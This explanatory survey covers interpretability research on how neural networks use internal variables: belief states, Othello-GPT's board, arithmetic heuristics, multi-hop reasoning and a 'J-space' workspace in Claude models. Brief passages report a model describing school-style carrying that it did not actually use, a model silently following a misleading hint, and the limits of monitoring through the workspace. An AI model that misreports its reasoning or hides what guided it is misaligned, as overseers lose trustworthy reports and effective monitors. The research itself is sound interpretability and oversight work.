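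A network can also end up combining both solutions. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a task that a network could solve by remembering labels in its weights or by reading them from the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In-context learning appeared first and then faded. The final strategy combined the two, and they shared parts of the same circuit. Varma and colleagues mention other experiments in which in-context learning faded without weight decay but remained strong with it, as they would expect from their theory.

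### Beliefs about hidden states

Other experiments use sequences in which the latent variable keeps changing. Suppose a process repeatedly produces two random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. The third digit therefore equals the second if the first was 0, and is the opposite of the second if the first was 1. An ideal observer has to remember the first digit, although it doesn't affect the forecast of the second, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

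Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers to predict the next symbol in this process and others. In one process with three hidden states, an observer's belief is a set of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal pattern. A linear probe recovered this pattern from the network's activations, even though the training data did not include the hidden states.

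For the process with matching digits, the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to recover the beliefs, because the last layer tended to merge beliefs that gave the same next forecast. The network therefore kept more information than it needed for its next forecast. A plausible reason is that training also scores later forecasts, which can draw on earlier activations. These beliefs correspond closely to causal states, but here the probe found them inside the network as well as in its predictions.

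The probe results don't show that the network used the beliefs. That would take an intervention like Mohammadpour and Franke's.

### Removing the bypass

An ordinary transformer can bypass any summary it forms of the past, because its later calculations still have access to the original input. In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without this bypass. They further trained Qwen language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, rather than training small networks from scratch. The models had to predict what a player would see next in text-based games, where each description reveals only part of the game's state.

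In two of the designs, the model first writes a list of facts that summarises the game so far. With leaky mediation, it predicts the next description from both the list and the full history. With strict mediation, it has to update the list after each action and predict the next description without seeing the history again.

If a strictly mediated model predicts perfectly, its list must contain everything from the history that matters for the next description. The reasoning is the same as in Zhang and colleagues' theorem about two-stage predictors. A leaky model can bypass its list, so it can predict perfectly even if it writes the same useless list every time. Good predictions are therefore evidence about the list only when the model has no bypass.

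Gao and colleagues scored the predictions and the lists from 0 to 1, based on how many of the stated facts were right and how many of the relevant facts they included. For a model with 4 billion parameters on the game TextWorld, the scores were:

| Steps ahead | Predictions, leaky | Predictions, strict | Lists, leaky | Lists, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.729 | 0.290 | 0.305 |
| 5 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.201 | 0.277 |
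| 9 | 0.433 | 0.570 | 0.106 | 0.210 |

The difference between the lists is small one step ahead, but at nine steps the strict model's score is almost twice as high. A score of 0.210 means the list was still poor, though. The two models were also trained differently, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

Gao and colleagues also rewarded the model for avoiding repetition and for leaving out facts that didn't help its predictions, because removing the bypass doesn't make the list compact. With these two rewards, the history was about 58 times as long as the list, compared with 24 times without them. As in the Gooder Regulator theorem, a small mediator required a separate pressure on memory. A drawback of strict mediation is that the model can't recover anything it leaves out of the list.

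### Memorised mistakes

A network can learn a rule and also memorise exceptions to it. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on data in which 5% of the answers were wrong. A network can reproduce random mistakes only by memorising them, so the researchers could compare memorised answers with answers that followed the rule.

In one task, a network answered two-step questions, each of which combined two facts. For example, if Adam's mentor is Drew and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen. The training data contained 800 single facts, each in five wordings, and 6,400 two-step questions. Another 1,600 two-step questions tested whether the network could combine facts in new ways. A lookup table would need all 8,000 two-step answers, but a network that first identifies Drew and then looks up his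 crush needs only the 800 single facts.

The other task was adding two four-digit numbers, and the networks trained on 40,000 of the 16 million possible sums. By the end of training, the networks reproduced both the correct training answers and the memorised mistakes almost perfectly, and they answered new questions almost perfectly too.

The addition network learned the general rule first. Some of its training answers were wrong, such as one that gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000, the network correctly answered nearly all the sums with wrong training answers, although it had never seen their correct answers. It started to reproduce the wrong answers only after step 5,000.

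The network still computed the right answers after memorising the wrong ones. Du and colleagues applied the network's final step after each layer to get an answer from each one. Partway through the network, this gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised wrong digit for about 10%. By the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%.

In the two-step task, a network could recall a memorised wrong answer without identifying the person in the middle. Du and colleagues removed the information about that person that linear probes could read from the activations. This did the most damage to correct answers on new questions, but it also made the network substantially worse at recalling the memorised wrong answers. Recalling them therefore depended partly on information about that person.

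In the addition network, memorising a wrong label involved small changes to neurons that already took part in adding. One neuron normally responded strongly when a sum fell within certain ranges. For 3536 + 4028, which is 7564 but was labelled 6108, the neuron's activation dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 after memorisation. When the researchers restored a later layer's activations to their values before memorisation, the network stopped making many of the memorised mistakes but still answered new sums correctly.

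Du and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't simply look up the wrong answer for each input. They reason that damaging any part of a lookup key should make retrieval fail, whereas disabling important parts of the network usually weakened the memorised answers only moderately. This is good evidence against a table that requires an exact match, but the kind of nearest-neighbour store Feldman describes could also degrade gradually.

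### Better information inside than in the output

As more training labels are wrong, a network's predictions on new inputs can become poor while its internal layers still contain useful information. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several kinds of image classifier after replacing 20–100% of the labels with random ones. They then used the same corrupted labels to build probes for the internal layers.

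One of their probes finds the main direction of the activations for each label, then gives a new image the label whose direction is closest. This can work because correctly labelled images are still the largest class in each group. With ten labels and 60% corruption, for instance, 46% of the images with a given label are correctly labelled on average, and each of the other nine classes makes up only about 6%.

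In most of the networks, accuracy on new images rose early in training and then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels. The accuracy of the best probes usually fell much less. Ketha and Ramaswamy then replaced the weights in each network's final layer with the directions from their probe. In most cases, this improved accuracy on new images without further training. The useful information had been available just before the output, but training had set the final weights to reproduce the wrong labels.

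Two results give reason not to credit training with all of this information. First, probes already performed well above chance on networks with random weights, because even a random network preserves much of the structure of an image. Second, the edit failed in many cases with ResNet-18, the most modern network tested, and often made its answers worse when fewer labels were wrong. In that network, the best probes were on early layers, which the edit doesn't affect.

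### The same picture from different networks

Two networks can produce the same output in very different ways, even when neither makes errors and no test questions are held out. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw pictures. Each network receives the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture.

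Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the program made random changes to the networks that drew them. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, using the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error. The two pictures were almost identical.

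The researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights altered a meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth was open, and often left the picture symmetrical. In the conventionally trained network, the changes mostly distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any feature. The Picbreeder network had computed the symmetry once and reused it, whereas the conventionally trained network had built the two sides separately.

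Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured, because it splits what could be one computation into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because unrelated features affect one another. In the terms used for predictors, the fractured network is closer to a patchwork of heuristics.

The architecture and the target were the same, so the difference came from how each network reached its solution. The Picbreeder networks developed through a long series of simpler pictures that people found interesting, while conventional training optimized for the final picture from the start. The comparison covers only three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and the networks are tiny. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models have similarly fractured representations.

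## What has been found inside large trained models

Researchers know the possible solutions in advance in a training experiment, but not for a model that has learned to play a board game or to predict text from the internet. They have to guess which internal variables such a model might use before they can test for them. Some of the variables they have found account for nearly all of the behaviour tested, and others for very little.

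### The board inside Othello-GPT

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. It has 25 million parameters, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Each Othello move places a disc on a board of 64 squares and flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as D3 and C5, without the board or the rules. The network could in principle have learned which moves tend to follow which without keeping track of the discs.

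Li and colleagues trained probes to decode the board from the network's activations. They then edited the activations until the probes decoded a board with one square changed, and compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on this new board. The edits reduced the average number of errors from about 2.7 to about 0.1. They worked equally well for boards that cannot arise in a legal game. A table of move sequences has no entries for such boards, so this is strong evidence that later layers use a board variable.

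Their successful probes were small neural networks, which might have computed part of the board state themselves. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed much of this doubt by changing the labels. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe could read the board, and simple additions to the activations were enough to control the predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly perfect accuracy for linear probes of the deeper layers, and success even with a network that had only one layer.

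### Narrow rules that compute a shared variable

A person would work out the board by replaying the game and flipping discs after each move. A network with one layer has little capacity for that. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found many independent rules in Othello-GPT, each covering a small part of the board. For example, one rule might be that if a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4 and C4 now belong to that player. This is often right, but it fails when the move captured discs in another direction. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network also used a single neat algorithm, but their best guess was that it had learned only a "bag of heuristics".

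OthelloGPT also seems to use many separate rules to get from the board to its predicted moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* uses short rules to describe about half of the neurons in one layer, such as one that detects when a particular diagonal move becomes legal. Disabling the neurons for one pattern harmed predictions of the matching moves several times as much as predictions of other moves.

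Othello-GPT therefore seems to use one patchwork to work out the board and another to choose moves from it. The two findings don't conflict, because the editing experiments establish that the network uses the board, and the studies of neurons describe how it computes the board. A predictor for the coin could work in a similar way. A few dozen narrow rules could each add to or subtract from a single stored number, which every forecast then depends on. Overwriting that number would change all the forecasts, even though no simple formula had produced it.

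Such a variable is only as reliable as the rules used to compute it. An engineer could read and adjust Othello-GPT's internal board, but that board might be wrong in unusual games where the rules fail. This may partly explain why the model trained on championship games did so badly in Vafa and colleagues' tests with random moves, since rules that suit expert play may not work for random moves.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, editing the model's internal board removed more than nine-tenths of the errors, so the model's predictions depended mostly on that board. The main exception may be the end of the game, where *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* reports hints of several separate circuits for predicting legal moves. When few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, a circuit that only finds empty squares could predict well without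 representing who owns each disc.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the experiments to seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and found that they learned similar representations of the board. This is some evidence that different networks converge on the same latent variable, but it comes from comparing the representations, not changing them. Othello is also a favourable case, because the legal moves depend entirely on the board and whose turn it is.

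### Adding without a carry

Two studies suggest why Mueller and colleagues found so little sign of a carry in language models.

In 2024 Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models answer short arithmetic questions. They found neurons that each responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted it. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another those from 130 to 160, and a third those ending in 8. Then 158 is the only answer whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues also called this a bag of heuristics, and concluded that it explained most of the models' accuracy on such questions.

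Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar but more organised mixture. The model added 36 and 59 by using one route to estimate the size of the answer and another to find its last digit. The second route relied on features, which are patterns of activation that usually have a recognisable meaning. One feature worked like a single entry in a 100-row table of last digits. It became active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and it favoured answers ending in 5.

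A model can add two numbers without a variable for the carry, which records whether the units digits total 10 or more. It can instead combine an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the sum must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

The last-digit feature was also active when the model had to add without being asked to, such as when working out a journal's year from its volume number. The model therefore used the same lookup table across tasks, unlike a patchwork of unrelated rules. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these clear cases may not be typical.

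### Texas, or a link from Dallas to Austin

A language model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by identifying Texas and then recalling its capital, or by using a stored direct association between Dallas and Austin. Identifying the state first takes less storage when the model has to answer many such questions.

The 2025 Anthropic study tested for this mediator by replacing the features for Texas with features for California, and Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin would not have produced that answer. But the researchers also found a route from Dallas to Austin that did not pass through Texas. The model used both routes at once, and the effect of the swap was strong enough here to outweigh the direct route.

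It is hard to tell from answers alone whether a model combines facts, because it may have learned a direct association instead. One question in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because that country often appears in text about her. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. Among questions for which the models knew both facts, the best models combined them correctly about 80% of the time when the missing middle step was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year.

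For *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts so that the models could not rely on old associations. A model might learn from one document who a fictional person married, and from another where the spouse was born. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts, although they could combine an invented fact with one from their original training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces similar failures in small transformers to upper layers that never learned to use the linking item, such as the spouse, for facts seen only on their own.

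Small language models still have this problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models recalled nearly all the separate facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. They often gave the result of the first step as their answer, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This suggests that they had found that result but had not used it in the second step.

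Models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models read the birth years of three people and three statements that each matched another person's birth year to one of theirs. They then had to give the birth year of one of these other people, which required combining two sentences. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the one-in-three accuracy of guessing.

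### Longer chains in the newest models

Larger models do much better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested models that had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. A model has to find the number 86 before it can answer radon, and the question and answer are unlikely to have appeared together in its training data. Greenblatt chose combinations of unrelated facts and made sure always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

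GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, correctly answered 60% and 34%. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini scored only 46% and 18% without first receiving filler text that counted from 1 to 300. The filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the network more positions at which to calculate. Greenblatt notes a small chance that Gemini's scores are too high, because its reasoning can't be switched off and some of it might have gone unreported.

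OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, can manage longer chains. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Rohan Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Several of the questions ended in the same way. The model had to find a capital city, identify the inventor its airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differed in how they identified the city:

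| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The questions were new, so the model is unlikely to have stored whole answers to them. Accuracy would also fall steadily, as it did, if each extra step gave the model another chance to fail. Subramani accepts that Astra may skip some steps, for example by linking Einstein directly to the Danube. Nobody changed anything inside the model, so these results don't identify the variables it used. Subramani also describes the study as unsystematic.

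Astra's improvement may come from passing its activations through some layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts. It would also let the layers that store a fact use an intermediate result that the network computes only after those layers.

### A workspace that many processes read

A variable for Texas is more useful if the model can also use it to answer questions about the state's flower, its governor or its largest city. In neuroscience, global workspace theory proposes that the brain makes information reusable in this way through a shared store that many specialised processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic's researchers in 2026, describes a search for a similar store in language models.

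For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations would make the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to exclude effects specific to one context. This technique is called the Jacobian lens, and the researchers call combinations of a small number of these directions "J-space". Typically, about 25 directions are active at any point in a text.

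To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The direction for "spider" became active in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers swapped the activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

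Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which supports the view that the model used the middle step to work out the answer. The alternative is that the swap worked because the direction for "spider" partly overlapped with the direction for "8", so replacing "spider" with "ant" also inserted some of the answer "6".

The researchers then tested whether the J-space played a special role. They built a separate representation of each middle step by averaging the activations from many prompts that implied it, and split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only about 10–15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the outside part. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed while swapping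 the outside part, the 28% fell to 6%, so most of the outside part's effect also passed through the J-space.

The same method revealed intermediate results in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the ranking in that order through the layers. Separate interventions showed that the calculation depended on the same layers. A model could therefore use a mix of heuristics for each addition and still pass the result to the next step as a single variable.

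### How much passes through the workspace

If the workspace is shared, one swap should change the answers to many questions. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the answers about its capital, language and continent. The workspace paper tested this with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 trials, or 53%. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for number words.

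*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) applied a similar method to a model that accepts images. The model received an image of a Canadian flag and had to name the administrative division containing the country's capital. Changing the model's internal representation of the country from Canada to Greece, with the same flag as input, switched the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The same kind of change failed when the model had to give the code of an airport serving the capital.

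Some behaviour bypasses the workspace. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Results were similar across eight passages. The model must have used another representation of the language for writing.

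In another experiment, the model had to break lines of text at a regular width. It did so correctly without any number appearing in the J-space, and swapping numbers there did not change where it broke the lines. When asked how long a line was, the model did use the J-space, and a swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use the same information in different forms for different behaviours, and an engineer who monitors only the J-space could miss behaviours that do not depend on it. The researchers acknowledge that a harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space if training had made it automatic enough.

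To test what the model could do without much of the workspace, they also removed the ten most active directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and on judging whether a text was positive or negative barely changed. Scores on mathematical problems fell less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could store intermediate results in the text. Scores also fell sharply on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions, though many of these seem to need only a single lookup, of the kind that Engram's tables provide. It is therefore hard to predict which tasks depend on the workspace.

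The 30% of two-step swaps that failed in the larger models may have failed because the model used a direct association, or because the swap changed only part of the variable. The method finds only concepts that match a single token, so it can miss an idea such as "prompt injection", which takes two. The researchers also could not make sense of some of the words it produced.

Readers of *A global workspace in language models*, an online post about the research, raised further objections. One argued that the researchers had found useful directions but not a separate channel, because the directions cover the whole space of activations if any number of them can be combined. Another tested whether the method could detect when Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, had followed a misleading hint without saying so, and found that it did no better than counting words in the model's written answer. That test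 covered one behaviour in one model, but it suggests that a variable can be important for a model's reasoning without being a reliable warning sign.

### Visual tokens with contents that hardly matter

Anthropic's researchers found a mediator that nobody had deliberately built. Designers of some image-processing models have tried to build one, with less success. Before answering a question about an image, these models generate a series of internal states instead of words. Learned markers open and close the series, and the states between them, called slots, are supposed to hold visual information that is hard to put into words.

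Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, tested whether the slots do this. They examined three training methods, each at two stages. They designed one of the methods to give the slots the best chance of storing useful visual information. Their best model averaged 69.7% on four tests of detailed image perception, compared with 66.9% for a similarly trained model without slots.

The researchers first replaced the slots' contents with zeros, random values or a fixed pattern. Average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 percentage points in any of the six models. They then removed the image but supplied the slots that the model had produced while it could see the image. For one of their models, accuracy was 84.5% with the image and 22.8% without it. Supplying the slots without the image raised accuracy to only 27.6%, which closed 7.8% of the gap, although few examples were suitable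 for this test.

Zeros and random values rarely occur in normal runs, so Guo and colleagues also swapped slots between real examples. If the slots stored visual evidence, the model should sometimes have given the other example's answer. It did so in only 5.3–12.7% of cases, whereas guessing would have produced it 25% of the time.

The markers mattered more than the slots. Guo and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly with the slots and markers but not without them. In most models from two of the methods, deleting the slots but keeping the markers preserved 78–100% of these correct answers.

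The models still had access to the image while answering, so information could bypass the slots, just as it could bypass the intended mediator in Gao and colleagues' leaky models. The models also attended to a smaller part of the image while generating the slots than while answering, so the slots and markers may help by directing attention rather than storing visual information. This explanation fits some models better than others. Models trained to match the image's own internal representation came to depend strongly on the markers, while those trained to copy another model's internal states did not, even when their accuracy was almost the same.
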